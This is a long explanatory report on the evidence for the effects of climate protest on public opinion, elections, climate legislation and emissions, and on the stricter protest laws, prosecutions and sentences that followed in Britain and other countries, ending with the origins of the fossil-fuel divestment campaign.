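Social Change Lab reached a more favourable conclusion in *Protest and the Ballot Box*, an analysis of polls from Britain, Sweden and Germany. It reports that disruptive climate protests can shift voting intentions towards pro-climate parties. Streyczek's results suggest that it is difficult to separate the effects of protests from those of the surrounding news, even with daily local data.

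### What the review of 50 studies adds

*The Impacts of Climate Activism*, a review by Thomas-Walters and colleagues, reports strong evidence that activism affects public opinion. "Strong" refers to confidence that an effect exists, not to its size. The review found little evidence that protests reduce support for climate policy.

Most of the 50 studies measure intermediate outcomes, such as opinion and news coverage, and very few examine whether effects last. Commons Library mentions a finding that places with more environmental activism in the 1970s had cleaner air decades later, which matches the Earth Day study. That study measured carbon monoxide, which comes largely from car exhausts. Catalytic converters remove carbon monoxide without reducing a car's carbon dioxide emissions, so the finding is poor evidence that activism slows climate change.

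Published studies probably make protest look more effective than it is, because a clear effect is easier to publish than a null result. *Protest movements*, an earlier review of research on protest in general, found five sound studies of nonviolent protest and voting. Four reported significant positive effects, and the fifth had mixed results. The review acknowledged that there was "obviously" some publication bias.

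A study can reduce this problem by choosing protests regardless of whether they seemed to succeed. *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (Gethin and Pons, 2024) used a database of nearly all American protests to identify 14 movements between 2017 and 2022, on subjects including the environment, gun control and immigration. According to Streyczek's summary, most of the major protests failed to shift public opinion, probably because they received too little news coverage. The German climate protests that raised concern had all been on the evening news, so they may be exceptional.

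In *A systematic review of the outcomes of sustained environmental collective action*, Gulliver, Star and colleagues found that studies gave inconsistent amounts of evidence for their causal claims, and called for more research on failed campaigns and on countries outside the wealthy West. Almost everything known about climate protest and public opinion comes from democracies with a free press and fairly tolerant police.

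The German voting results may not apply to many other democracies. Fabel and colleagues point out that Germany's proportional electoral system lets smaller parties grow, that climate awareness was already high and that many towns had a local Green party. Under Britain's first-past-the-post system, a party that gains one percentage point in every constituency may not win any more seats.

### The Greens' later losses

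The Greens joined the national government after the 2021 election and were also in the governing coalitions of 10 of Germany's 16 states, according to CESifo's *When Skipping School is a Good Deed* (2022). Their vote then fell:

| Election | Before the strikes | After the strikes | Most recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament | 10.7% (2014) | 20.5% (2019) | 11.9% (2024) |
| German federal | 8.9% (2017) | 14.8% (2021) | 11.6% (2025) |

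The German Greens later lost nearly all of their 2019 gain in European elections and about half of their 2021 gain in federal elections. Governing parties often lose support, and the Greens governed during an energy crisis and high inflation. In 2019, people could also support the climate strikers without knowing what climate policy would cost them. The Greens then became closely identified with a 2023 law on replacing gas and oil boilers, and many homeowners feared they could not afford the replacement.

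The share of Germans who supported the climate movement fell from 68% in 2021 to 34% in May 2023, according to a survey by the research group More in Common, reported in Clean Energy Wire's *Support for climate movement halves as Germans reject street blockades*. Support fell in all parts of society, and far more people than before said that protests often went too far. The decline coincided with the rise of Last Generation, but also with the energy crisis. Many respondents still saw a need for strong action by the movement, so they had not necessarily turned against its aims.

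This fall is far larger than any change in the field studies, but those studies measured concern and votes, not approval of the movement. Last Generation's blockades may have made the movement much less popular while leaving concern about the climate largely intact. The University of Copenhagen's *The Paradox of Climate Protest* (2025) likewise reports that disruptive protests raise awareness of climate change but risk a backlash.

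The Earth Day study found the longest-lasting effects among people who were at school at the time. Many of the 2019 strikers can now vote, but they have not become a reliable source of Green votes. In Germany, the Greens' share among voters aged 18 to 24 fell from about 23% in the 2021 federal election to about 10% in 2025, according to exit polls. The Left was the most popular party in that age group in 2025. It also supports strong climate policy but campaigned mainly on rents and the cost of living.

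## Effects on laws and government decisions

Several governments adopted climate measures during or soon after large protests. In the four best-known cases, officials or political parties had started work on the subject before the protests peaked. Protest probably affected the timing and wording of these measures more than their content, though Germany's carbon price may be an exception.

### Why an effect on policy is hard to show

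The effect of protest on a law is hard to isolate because a parliament usually passes a given law only once, and elections, court rulings, scientific reports and energy prices may also have influenced it.

The people involved also have reasons to mislead. Ministers rarely admit to giving in to lawbreakers, since that would invite more blockades. Berglund and colleagues report that Keir Starmer and Rachel Reeves of the Labour Party called Just Stop Oil "pathetic" when their party, like the group, wanted to end new oil and gas licences. Activists need victories to keep their supporters and donors. Dated documents are therefore more useful than either side's account. If a measure was under way before the protests, they did not start it, but they may have sped it up or kept opponents from stopping it.

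### Britain's climate emergency and net-zero law

The Climate Change Act of 2008 originally required Britain to cut its emissions by 80% by 2050. On 15 October 2018, a week after a UN scientific report on limiting warming to 1.5°C, ministers asked their official advisers, the Committee on Climate Change, whether to tighten the target. Extinction Rebellion launched two weeks later.

Extinction Rebellion's occupation of central London ended on 25 April 2019. Environment secretary Michael Gove met some of the group's members on 30 April but would not promise to declare a climate emergency. The next day the House of Commons approved a Labour motion declaring one, and the government chose not to oppose it. Labour's leader, Jeremy Corbyn, said that groups like Extinction Rebellion were forcing politicians to listen. On 2 May the Committee on Climate Change recommended a target of net zero by 2050,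 which became law on 27 June.

The wording of the emergency declaration is the clearest sign of the protesters' influence, because it was one of their demands. But Bristol's city council had already declared an emergency in November 2018, and the Commons motion had no legal force. The 2050 date came from the committee and was 25 years later than Extinction Rebellion wanted. Parliamentary committees also set up a citizens' assembly in 2020, but its 108 members could only advise on how to meet the 2050 target.

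Protest may have helped the law pass quickly. The chancellor, Philip Hammond, had warned that net zero would cost more than £1 trillion, yet Parliament approved the target within eight weeks of the committee's advice. But prime minister Theresa May was about to leave office and had her own reasons to want a lasting achievement. Labour has kept the target since taking power in 2024. The Conservatives, who introduced it, promised in October 2025 to repeal the whole Climate Change Act.

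### Germany's 2019 climate package

Germany's governing parties had promised a climate law in their coalition agreement of March 2018, five months before Greta Thunberg's first strike. Germany was also likely to miss binding EU targets for emissions from transport and buildings, which would have forced it to buy allowances from other member states.

The agreement did not promise a national carbon price, a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide from fuels such as petrol and heating oil. Leading Christian Democrats still rejected a carbon tax in the spring of 2019. The strikes followed, and the Greens did well in the European election that May. In July Chancellor Angela Merkel said the young protesters had led her government to tackle climate change more decisively. On 20 September, as the strikers marched, the coalition agreed to a carbon price.

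The carbon price would start at €10 a tonne in 2021, which adds about three cents to a litre of petrol. Fridays for Future had asked for €180, the Federal Environment Agency's estimate of the damage a tonne causes. The movement called the package a scandal and went on strike again in November to demand a fresh start. Merkel defended the package by saying politics is about what is possible.

The Greens sat in enough state governments to block the package's tax measures in the upper house, and in December they helped raise the starting carbon price to €25 a tonne. In 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a case brought by complainants including Luisa Neubauer of Fridays for Future. It found that the new climate law left too much of the burden of cutting emissions to the years after 2030. Within months the government moved the deadline for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

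Germany still has its carbon price, which is between €55 and €65 a tonne in 2026, and its target of climate neutrality by 2045. In 2024, however, it dropped the binding annual emissions limits for individual sectors, which had put particular pressure on the transport ministry.

### The Dutch vote on fossil subsidies

Extinction Rebellion's Dutch branch repeatedly blocked the A12 motorway in The Hague to demand an end to fossil-fuel subsidies, and from 9 September 2023 it did so every day. Most of these subsidies are tax breaks, such as lower energy taxes for heavy users. The government had already announced plans that spring to remove some of them. On 19 September it published its own estimate of the total, about €40 billion to €46 billion a year.

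On 10 October the lower house of parliament asked the government to draw up scenarios for phasing out the subsidies, including one that would take only two years. Extinction Rebellion suspended the blockades the same day. Given this sequence, the blockades very plausibly had some influence on the timing, and they had made an obscure part of the tax code national news. But parliament had only asked for options and had not abolished any subsidies. A general election was also six weeks away, which gave parties their own reasons to take a position.

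Geert Wilders's far-right Party for Freedom, which opposes most climate policy, won that election. Extinction Rebellion returned to the A12 in February 2024. There has been no general phase-out of fossil fuel subsidies since, and the Netherlands extended one of them, a temporary cut in fuel duty, through 2026.

### The end of new North Sea licences

Just Stop Oil first claimed victory in May 2023, the day after the Sunday Times reported that Labour would block new North Sea developments. In its statement *Labour supports no new oil and gas*, the group called this a win for civil resistance. When it announced the end of its protests in 2025, it described itself as "one of the most successful civil resistance campaigns in recent history", according to Newbury Today's *Environmental campaign group Just Stop Oil announces end to direct action*.

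In 2021, before Just Stop Oil existed, Starmer promised a "hard-edged timetable" for ending exploration, as Dunne (2023) points out in *Factcheck*. That year the International Energy Agency also said a path to net zero by 2050 left no room for oil and gas expansion. A review led by a former Conservative energy minister and a committee chaired by another Conservative MP later recommended an end date for licensing. In a YouGov poll published on 30 May 2023, 40% supported Labour's pledge and 22% opposed it.

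The protests helped put licences in the news, which may have encouraged Labour to make the pledge firmer or announce it earlier. They also made the pledge riskier for Labour. Prime minister Rishi Sunak said that "eco-zealots" appeared to be writing Labour's energy policy, and his government used the group behind the protests to justify issuing more licences.

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto not to issue licences to explore new fields, and Full Fact's *Has the government issued new licences to explore new oil and gas* (2025), a tracker updated in October 2026, found that the government had issued none. The promise was narrower than Just Stop Oil's demand, which the group defined in 2023 as a halt to all future licences and consents for exploration, development and production. A company needs consent to develop a field even if it already holds a licence.

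| | Just Stop Oil's demand in 2023 | Government policy in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences to explore new fields | None | None issued; a bill before Parliament would end them by law |
| Further production in areas already explored | No new licences or consents | Allowed under new "Transitional Energy Certificates" |
| Consent for fields that already have licences | None | Jackdaw approved; Rosebank undecided |

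The ban is part of the Energy Independence Bill, introduced on 4 November 2026. Ministers present it as a manifesto commitment in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Energy reforms to cut bills and put power back in people's hands* (2026), and estimate that the new certificates could unlock around 60 million barrels of oil. They have given the ban little emphasis since. The department's announcement of the bill's second reading on 2 December, *Energy Secretary to protect Britain from “broken” energy system* (2026), concentrates on household bills and does not mention the ban.

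Support has also weakened in Scotland. In 2023 Just Stop Oil counted the Scottish government among the supporters of "no new oil", but the first minister now opposes the UK government's ban, according to Holyrood's *John Swinnney opposes UK Government move to ban new oil and gas* (2026).

The government's approval of the Jackdaw gas field in October 2026 makes it harder to claim a victory for climate activists. Shell expects the field to supply about 6.5% of British gas production at its peak, according to Euronews' *UK gives green light to controversial North Sea gas project* (2026). Labour MPs are divided over the much larger Rosebank oil field, and prime minister Andy Burnham said on 3 December that a decision would come "soon" (PoliticsHome's *Government Taking 'Extra Time' To Get Rosebank Decision Right, Says PM* (2026)). The decision is likely to slip into 2027, according to IBTimes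 UK's *Rosebank Oil Field Decision Faces 2027 Delay As Labour Split Deepens* (2026).

Burnham's government had to decide on the two fields only because the campaign groups Greenpeace and Uplift had won a lawsuit. In January 2025 a Scottish court ruled that the previous government had approved the fields unlawfully, since it had ignored the emissions from burning their oil and gas. The ruling concerned consents for these two projects, although Just Stop Oil said in a 2025 statement that the courts had found new licences unlawful.

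### Research on protest and legislation

Statistical studies can look for a pattern across many laws. Most cover the United States, where researchers can compare decades of newspaper reports on protests with the record of Congress.

Giugni (2007), in *Useless Protest?*, used data from 1975 to 1995 to test three possibilities. Protest might change policy by itself. It might first win over the public or politicians, who then change policy. Or it might work only when a strong movement, political allies and favourable public opinion are present together. The results favoured the third possibility, though the effect was small. Giugni measured policy by government spending, which is easy to compare between years but misses a lot. For example, a rule that makes companies pay for cleaner factories hardly appears in the federal budget.

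*Where and How Do Movements Matter?* (Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy, 2006) examined the environmental movement's effect on congressional hearings, at which committees take evidence on a problem, and on the passage of laws between 1961 and 1990. More movement activity was associated with more hearings, and more hearings with more laws, but movement activity by itself had no direct effect on the number of laws. In the version published as *Movement organizations, synergistic tactics* (2010), a direct effect appeared only when protest and institutional activity, such as lobbying and testifying, were both high. *Cross-Cutting Influences*, by Susan Olzak and Sarah Soule, covers the same years and also found that protest had no direct effect on legislation.

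Jon Agnone, one of the three researchers behind the hearings study, reached a much more favourable conclusion about protest in his own work. He analysed 406 pro-environmental bills that Congress passed between 1960 and 1994 and found protest more effective than working inside the system, according to the University of Washington's *Research shows protests get action on the environment* (2004). He again found a direct effect in a later article covering the years to 1998, according to the Climate Emergency Fund. These different results from the same researcher suggest that the findings depend on which laws and years a study includes and what else it controls for.

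More recent protests seem to have had little effect on American legislation. *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests* (Gethin and Pons, 2024) found that the waves of protest between 2017 and 2022 generated a lot of online activity but barely changed the policies that politicians proposed or adopted. The exception was the Black Lives Matter movement, which increased legislative activity on racial issues after the police killing of George Floyd.

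Gulliver and colleagues reviewed research on a wider range of environmental campaigns in 2022. Of 113 papers, 37 claimed complete success, 44 mixed results, and 18 mostly failure. Researchers tend to choose campaigns that achieved something, so these figures are not a success rate. Only 12 of the papers reported political outcomes.

### Setting the agenda or making change possible

This evidence could mean that protest decides what politicians discuss but rarely what they enact. The congressional hearings fit this reading, as does a German study by Schürmann, summarised by the Climate Emergency Fund. It found that members of parliament whose districts had more Fridays for Future protests posted more about the climate on Facebook and engaged more with climate policy in debates. Protesters in Britain got a declaration and those in the Netherlands got a request for options, but advisers and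 ministers kept control of the details.

The other reading is that insiders had good proposals but could not get them adopted until protest changed the politics. Economists had recommended a carbon price for years before Germany's coalition accepted one. The American finding that protest and lobbying work best together also supports this view. *Friends or Foes*, a study of more than 12,000 environmental bills in Congress, supports it in a different way. It found that bills did better when their sponsors had voting records close to the middle of Congress, so protesters need allies whom moderate politicians will follow.

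The agenda-setting interpretation fits more of the cases, but it can understate how much timing matters. Britain's main parties agreed on net zero in 2019 but no longer do. Nobody can establish that protest brought the law forward, but if it did, even by a few years, Britain might not have the target without it.

### Effects on emissions

There is even less evidence on emissions. *Going Green*, a study of American states from 1990 to 2007, found that carbon dioxide emissions fell where environmental protest increased. The link remained after the researchers accounted for each state's environmental policies, fuel taxes, political attitudes and dependence on fossil fuels. This is slightly puzzling, because the most obvious way for protest to reduce emissions is by changing policy. Protest may have led to better enforcement or put pressure on companies, but the states where it grew may also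 have been changing in ways the study did not measure.

Michigan State University's *Environmental activism works, study shows* describes a similar study, but it measured "environmentalism" by politicians' voting records, so it provides little evidence about protest.

Protesters can also act more directly by trying to block particular projects. About a quarter of the projects that environmental protesters targeted were delayed or cancelled, according to the review summarised by Commons Library. Some of these projects may have been in trouble already, and other producers can replace part of the lost fuel. Still, a single decision can involve large emissions. By Dunne's figures, burning Rosebank's 325 million barrels of oil and gas would release about 150 million tonnes of greenhouse gases.

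The licence ban will take much longer to affect emissions. Just Stop Oil says it has kept 4.4 billion barrels of oil in the ground, equivalent to more than 13 Rosebank oil fields. But a new licence takes 28 years on average to lead to production, so most of any oil the ban keeps in the ground would otherwise have been extracted in the 2050s. A future government could start issuing licences again long before then.

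## How states have responded: new offences, prison and lawsuits

Climate protest has had a clearer effect on protest law than on climate law. Britain has passed three acts restricting protest since 2022, and its judges have given nonviolent activists prison sentences of several years. Elsewhere, governments and companies have used heavy fines, criminal-organisation charges and lawsuits. These penalties have probably deterred some people, but many of the most committed activists expected prison and protested anyway.

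### Britain's new offences

In England and Wales, the Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022 replaced the offence of public nuisance that judges had developed over centuries with a written one. Since 28 June 2022, anyone who intentionally or recklessly obstructs the public in using a right, such as the right to travel along a road, commits a crime unless they have a reasonable excuse. The obstruction does not have to be serious.

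The new offence carries a maximum sentence of ten years. The old one had no upper limit, so the new one is formally milder, but judges took the ten-year maximum as a sign of how seriously Parliament regarded such protests. In October 2022 Morgan Trowland and Marcus Decker of Just Stop Oil closed a bridge on the M25 by climbing it. Trowland was sentenced to three years in prison. The Court of Appeal upheld his sentence in 2023, but its *R v Hallam and Others Judgment* (2025) describes it as severe.

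The Public Order Act 2023 dealt with particular tactics, including "locking on", which means attaching oneself to a person, an object or the ground in a way that could cause serious disruption. The act's list of key national infrastructure includes oil and gas facilities, railways and most main roads, so the police could use the act against people who marched slowly down an ordinary street.

| Offence | Source | Maximum prison term |
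|---|---|---|
| Public nuisance | 2022 act | 10 years |
| Causing serious disruption by tunnelling | 2023 act | 3 years |
| Breaching a court injunction | Contempt of court | 2 years |
| Interfering with key national infrastructure | 2023 act | 12 months |
| Locking on | 2023 act | 6 months |

Ministers also tried to change the law without a new act. The police can impose conditions on a protest, such as a route or an end time, if it threatens "serious disruption". Early in 2023 the House of Lords rejected a government attempt to broaden that term. The home secretary, Suella Braverman, then broadened it by regulation, defining serious disruption as anything "more than minor". The civil liberties group Liberty sued, and in May 2024 the High Court ruled the regulations unlawful because "serious" cannot mean "more than minor". Labour continued the government's appeal after taking office and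 lost in May 2025. The ruling left in place a similar definition that the 2023 act uses for its own offences, because British judges cannot strike down an act of Parliament.

Labour then passed the Crime and Policing Act 2026, whose protest provisions came into force on 29 June. Byline Times (2026) lists a new offence of concealing one's identity in police-designated areas and a ban on protesting outside politicians' homes. Section 165 also requires senior officers to consider the "cumulative" effect of repeated protests when deciding whether to impose conditions. *Understanding Your Protest Rights Under the Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a guide by the law firm Hodge Jones & Allen, which defends protesters, calls this the most controversial new power. The duty covers separate protests in the same area, so a climate march could face restrictions partly because other groups had marched there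 before.

### Injunctions and contempt of court

Landowners, oil companies and the agency that runs England's motorways have obtained injunctions, court orders that forbid people to protest at particular sites. An injunction can apply to "persons unknown", meaning anyone who later turns up and knows about it. Anyone who breaches one is in contempt of court, and a judge decides the case without a jury. In November 2021, before either of the new protest acts was passed, a court jailed nine Insulate Britain supporters for three to six months for blocking the M25 in breach of an injunction.

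This route is quicker than a prosecution and lets a company start the case itself. It also makes ordinary criminal charges more serious. Louise Lancaster, one of the five people who planned Just Stop Oil's M25 protests in November 2022, was already under a suspended prison order for climbing a gantry over the same motorway that July.

### What defendants may tell a jury

Activists on trial often admit what they did and hope the jury will consider it justified. Judges have narrowed the defences available to them. In 2022 the Court of Appeal ruled that the right to protest does not excuse causing significant damage to property. In 2024 it ruled out another defence, that the owners would have consented to the damage if they had known enough about climate change.

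Judges can also stop defendants from explaining their reasons when those reasons have no legal relevance. Early in 2023 a London judge jailed three Insulate Britain defendants for seven or eight weeks for contempt because they had disobeyed his order not to talk to the jury about subjects such as climate change and fuel poverty. His position was that a jury should decide whether someone broke the law, not whether they had a good cause. Critics reply that jurors can't judge defendants fairly without hearing why they acted.

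A jury may still acquit, whatever the judge thinks of the evidence. The government tried to prosecute Trudi Warner, a retired social worker, for standing outside a court with a sign telling jurors so, but in April 2024 a High Court judge refused to allow the case. According to *Save Britain's Juries*, a 38 Degrees campaign petition, the barrister Rajiv Menon faces up to two years in prison over a closing speech to a jury.

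### The M25 planners

On 2 November 2022, Roger Hallam and four others spoke at a Just Stop Oil recruitment meeting on Zoom. Hallam said if people climbed gantries all around the M25 at the right time of day, the motorway would fill and traffic would back up onto the roads that feed it. He said this would cause "a hundred times more disruption" than two or three people could. A journalist from the Sun had joined the call and passed a recording to the police.

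From 7 to 10 November, the police arrested 45 people who had climbed gantries or tried to. The prosecution calculated that the protests delayed 708,523 vehicles by a total of 50,856 hours and cost the economy £769,966. The Metropolitan Police alone spent more than £1 million. The average delay was just over four minutes per vehicle, but some people were delayed long enough to miss funerals.

The trial judge, Christopher Hehir, found that the five had done more than take part in a Zoom call, which is what supporters often say they went to prison for. Daniel Shaw recruited and trained climbers, and Lancaster rented accommodation for them and bought equipment. The police arrested Lucia Whittaker de Abreu and Cressida Gethin when they were dressed and equipped to climb.

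In July 2024, after a four-week trial, a jury convicted all five of conspiracy to cause a public nuisance. When sentencing them, Hehir considered the disruption they had caused and the greater disruption they had intended, as the law requires. If the whole motorway had come to a standstill, he said, the consequences for food supplies and public order would have been catastrophic. All five had previous convictions from protests, knew about the injunction and were on bail in other cases. He thought they would offend again unless "exemplary sentences" deterred them. He also told them they had "crossed the line from concerned campaigner to fanatic", according to The Independent's *Just Stop Oil founder jailed for record five years over M25 motorway* (2024).

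The Court of Appeal reduced all five sentences in March 2025:

| | July 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Roger Hallam | 5 years | 4 years |
| Daniel Shaw | 4 years | 3 years |
| Louise Lancaster | 4 years | 3 years |
| Lucia Whittaker de Abreu | 4 years | 2½ years |
| Cressida Gethin | 4 years | 2½ years |

The appeal judges agreed that the offence was worse than Trowland's, but said Hehir had made two mistakes. He had given the defendants no credit for acting out of conscience, which can make an offender less blameworthy even when the protest is extreme. When sentencing, he had also failed to consider their rights to free expression and peaceful assembly under the European Convention on Human Rights. Trespassing weakened those rights without removing them. Gethin got a larger reduction because she was only 20 at the time. Hehir had thought her too intelligent and well educated for her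 age to matter, but the appeal judges said intelligence is not the same as maturity.

The ruling was only a modest win for protesters. It cut the five sentences from a total of 21 years to 15, which is still a lot for a nonviolent offence. Eleven other Just Stop Oil supporters appealed at the same hearing, but the Court of Appeal's *R v Hallam and Others Press Summary* (2025) shows that only one succeeded, and her sentence fell from 20 months to 18. The court decided that throwing soup at *Sunflowers* was shocking but not violent, so human rights law applied to that case too. Even so, it left the two protesters' sentences of 24 and 20 months unchanged.

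### How many people have gone to prison

The most comprehensive count is *Britain's Political Prisoners*, a report published in June 2026 by researchers at Queen Mary University of London and Defend Our Juries. Defend Our Juries is a campaign group, not a neutral observer. Amnesty International's *UK* (2026) reports that Defend Our Juries has organised mass civil disobedience against the government's ban on Palestine Action.

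*Prison 'used more' for climate, genocide activists* (Montague, 2026), which is based on a press release from Defend Our Juries, summarises a report on 286 cases of climate and Palestine protesters imprisoned since 2019. In the 256 cases with usable data, people spent an average of 28 weeks in custody, and one in five spent more than a year. Contempt of court accounted for 40% of the cases and conspiracy for 17%. In 60% of the relevant cases, people spent longer in custody awaiting the outcome than their final sentence required.

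These figures combine climate protesters with Palestine protesters, who spent particularly long periods in custody before sentencing. The figures also exclude people who were arrested but never jailed, so they can't show how likely a climate protester is to go to prison.

Sentences still vary widely. In September 2026 a judge in Oxford gave suspended sentences to Daniel Knorr and Noah Crane, who had sprayed the Radcliffe Camera with washable orange paint that cost the university £2,985 to remove. They will go to prison only if they offend again within two years. According to Just Stop Oil, whose account is sympathetic to them, the judge ruled out their main defences before the trial and suggested that a guilty plea would keep them out of prison. Crane pleaded guilty and got 16 weeks. Knorr defended himself in front of a jury, was convicted, and got 20 weeks and £4,000 in costs.

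### Other countries

In cases against the climate group Last Generation, German prosecutors have used a law against forming a criminal organisation, which carries up to five years in prison. They can charge someone for belonging to or supporting the organisation without linking them to a particular blockade. The law also gives police wider surveillance powers, and Bavarian investigators listened to calls on the group's press phone, including some with journalists. Prosecutors in Neuruppin, near Berlin, charged five members in May 2024, and a Munich case against seven people has yet to come to trial. The courts must decide whether a group that mostly blocked roads, openly and under its own name, counts as a criminal organisation.

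Italy relied on fines instead. After activists threw paint at monuments and public buildings, it passed a law in January 2024 that lets officials fine people between €10,000 and €40,000 for defacing cultural property and up to €60,000 for damaging it, in addition to any criminal penalty. An activist who expects a few weeks in jail may find such a fine harder to bear, especially if it doesn't lead to a trial that journalists will cover. In 2025 Italy also made it a crime to block a road with one's body, punishable by up to two years in prison when several people do it together.

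In October 2021 Greenpeace activists delayed a gas tanker at the Spanish port of Sagunto for about 12 hours. Martínez (2026), in *València acoge el juicio con la mayor petición de penas en Europa*, reports that prosecutors sought five years for each of the 11 defendants, and that Greenpeace called this the heaviest demand against climate activists in Europe. The prosecutors halved their demand at the end of the trial. In October 2026 a court in Valencia acquitted all 11, because the offence of public disorder requires violence or intimidation serious enough to disturb the public peace, and there had been none. Prosecutors can still appeal (García 2026, *Legal victory for Greenpeace*).

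The acquittals came almost five years after the protest, and Greenpeace España's *Sentencia histórica* says the organisation had already paid €160,000 in other penalties. Even so, the case shows how much the wording of an offence matters. In England, the obstruction itself could have been enough for a conviction.

Around 20 American states have increased the penalties for trespassing on or damaging pipelines and other "critical infrastructure" since the protests against the Dakota Access pipeline in 2016 and 2017. Some of these laws also apply to organisations that help the trespassers. In Oklahoma, an organisation that conspires with them can be fined up to $1 million.

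The pipeline's owner, Energy Transfer, sued Greenpeace over the same protests, accusing it of defamation and of supporting trespass and property damage. Greenpeace said Indigenous activists had led the protests and its own role was small. In March 2025 a North Dakota jury awarded the company more than $660 million, which the judge later cut to about $345 million. Greenpeace regards the case as a SLAPP, a lawsuit meant to silence critics through legal costs, and has said it will keep fighting.

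The verdict is a warning for moderate organisations because an established charity has offices, staff and savings to lose, whereas a protester who chains himself to a digger usually has little money. If courts hold large groups liable for protests that other people led, those groups have a strong reason to keep well away from radicals, whatever their members think. That legal risk could outweigh any popularity they gain from a radical flank.

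### The case for tougher penalties, and against

Governments' first argument for these measures is that they protect the rights of other people. A driver trying to reach a hospital or a funeral has no say in oil policy and cannot end the blockade. The UK government says in its factsheet on the new offences, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), that it fully supports peaceful protest but that disruptive and dangerous tactics have become more common.

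British judges also distinguish persuasion from coercion. A large march may hold up traffic as a side effect of getting its message across. Hallam, by contrast, told the Zoom meeting that he wanted enough disruption to "force" the government to respond. Coercion is a serious objection in a democracy, because a few dozen people who can compel a government to act have more power than millions of voters. The objection is weaker against protesters who block a road for half an hour to get into the news, because they aren't forcing anyone to act.

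The other main argument for harsher sentences is that some protesters reoffend. English courts have traditionally been lenient with conscientious protesters, expecting restraint in return and reasoning that a light penalty might persuade them to respect the law. The courts now say that people who cause as much disruption as they can, and reoffend while on bail, have not kept their side of this bargain.

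The best-known critic is Michel Forst, the UN special rapporteur on environmental defenders under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on environmental rights that Britain has ratified. He argued in a 2024 position paper that states should tolerate some disruption, avoid punishing peaceful civil disobedience as they would ordinary crime, and address the environmental problems that prompt the protests. He attended part of the M25 trial and condemned the sentences. The Court of Appeal said judges should give his views no weight, because the treaty is not part of English law and because the defendants had been committing crimes rather than exercising rights under the treaty.

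Other critics are more worried about people who never intended to break the law. In *Written evidence submitted by the Network for Police Monitoring Lawyers Group*, the group told Parliament that even lawyers struggle to think of a protest activity that carries no risk of arrest. These lawyers represent protesters, but vague laws do tend to deter cautious people more than determined ones. In *New UK Law Includes Stifling New Protest Measures* (2026), Human Rights Watch questions whether the police needed the latest powers. Tens of thousands of people joined two opposing marches in London in May 2026, before those powers were available, and both were largely peaceful.

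### What the public thinks of prison

Public support for punishment depends heavily on the question asked. In February 2022, before most people had heard of Just Stop Oil, 35% of Britons told YouGov that protest policing was not strict enough, and only 16% thought it too strict. Almost two-thirds supported proposals to criminalise tactics such as blocking roads.

In a 2023 survey by Berglund and colleagues, 29% of respondents favoured prison for "non-violent but disruptive protest, such as blocking a road", 25% preferred alternatives such as a large fine or community service, and 39% wanted a minor punishment or none. The researchers deliberately asked this question before mentioning Just Stop Oil. When YouGov asked in 2024 about the sentences that the group's members had received, a majority welcomed them.

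Berglund and colleagues conclude that people are much more willing to support harsh treatment when they have Just Stop Oil in mind. This is plausible, but the surveys also differed in other ways. The M25 protests lasted four days and were far more disruptive than a typical roadblock, and respondents in 2024 were judging a decision a court had already made.

Just Stop Oil's unpopularity may therefore have made repression easier, but it did not start it. The 2022 act was already before Parliament when the group formed, and the Court of Appeal links the new public nuisance offence to Extinction Rebellion and Insulate Britain. Just Stop Oil had more to do with the 2023 act, since ministers cited its protests and the police used their new powers mainly against its members.

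### Deterrence, sympathy and secrecy

Tougher laws can explain only part of the decline in climate protest, and nobody has measured how large that part is. Just Stop Oil stopped for 17 months after its longest prison sentences, which fits a deterrent effect, and in August 2026 Liberty's *The ‘chilling effect’ on climate protest as temperatures soar across the UK* (2026) blamed the law for a quiet summer. But Extinction Rebellion had been shrinking since the pandemic, and lawful school strikes in Germany lost most of their participants without any threat of prison.

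The penalties evidently did not deter the core activists. The Court of Appeal noted that the M25 defendants had expected to go to prison for some time, and concluded that short sentences were not enough. But their willingness to go to prison could also suggest that longer sentences would not deter them either. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence, and someone who sits in the road waiting for the police is already certain of arrest. A longer sentence does keep that person off the roads for longer, and it may deter others who are less committed.

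Just Stop Oil kept protesting after Trowland received a three-year sentence in April 2023, and that summer was one of the group's busiest. About 60 people blocked the road outside Parliament in September 2026, two months after the latest powers came into force. After he was sentenced that month, Crane said he expected to break the law again.

Prison brought publicity, as Hallam had predicted in 2019. Berglund and colleagues found that coverage rose when the M25 planners went to prison. It brought much less sympathy from the general public. Support came mainly from people who already shared the cause, such as the 143 Oxford staff, students and alumni who signed a letter defending Knorr and Crane. Friends of the Earth and Greenpeace also intervened on the prisoners' side in the Court of Appeal. Severe sentences can thus push moderate groups to support radicals whose tactics they don't use,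 even when keeping their distance might do more for their popularity.

There is little sign that punishment has driven climate activists to violence, but it may have encouraged secrecy. Open civil disobedience makes sense when courts are likely to be more lenient towards protesters who are honest and restrained. As sentences lengthen, activists have more to gain from acting at night and leaving before the police arrive, as Shut the System does in Britain. Part of Last Generation also turned to covert action after the prosecutions in Germany, although its members had been debating sabotage for other reasons too.

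## Fossil-fuel divestment and its financial and political effects

Divestment campaigners rarely risk prison, because they mostly ask institutions to sell their own investments. More than 1,600 institutions have promised to give up at least some of their investments in fossil-fuel companies. The sales have probably cost the companies very little, but refusing them new loans may do more harm. The campaign seems to have changed how journalists and investors discuss fossil fuels.

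### From American campuses to pension funds

Students at several American colleges began campaigning for divestment in 2011, and in 2012 Unity College in Maine became the first to agree. That summer the writer Bill McKibben, a co-founder of 350.org, called the fossil-fuel industry "Public Enemy Number One" in a Rolling Stone article about the world's coal, oil and gas reserves. Burning all of those reserves would release 2,795 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about five times what the world could emit by 2050 with a reasonable chance of keeping warming below 2°C.

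350.org then launched Go Fossil Free, a campaign to help students pressure their universities. The researchers Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman write in The Conversation's *How Bill McKibben's radical idea of fossil fuel divestment transformed the climate debate* that the campaign hoped to restrict fossil-fuel companies' future cash flows, depress their share prices and "revoke the social license" of the industry, meaning the public's acceptance of its business. Some organisers cared less about the financial aims. Brett Fleishman, an analyst at 350.org, said in IR Impact's *Divestment campaign update* (2015) that the main purpose was to stigmatise the industry and create political space for restrictive laws.

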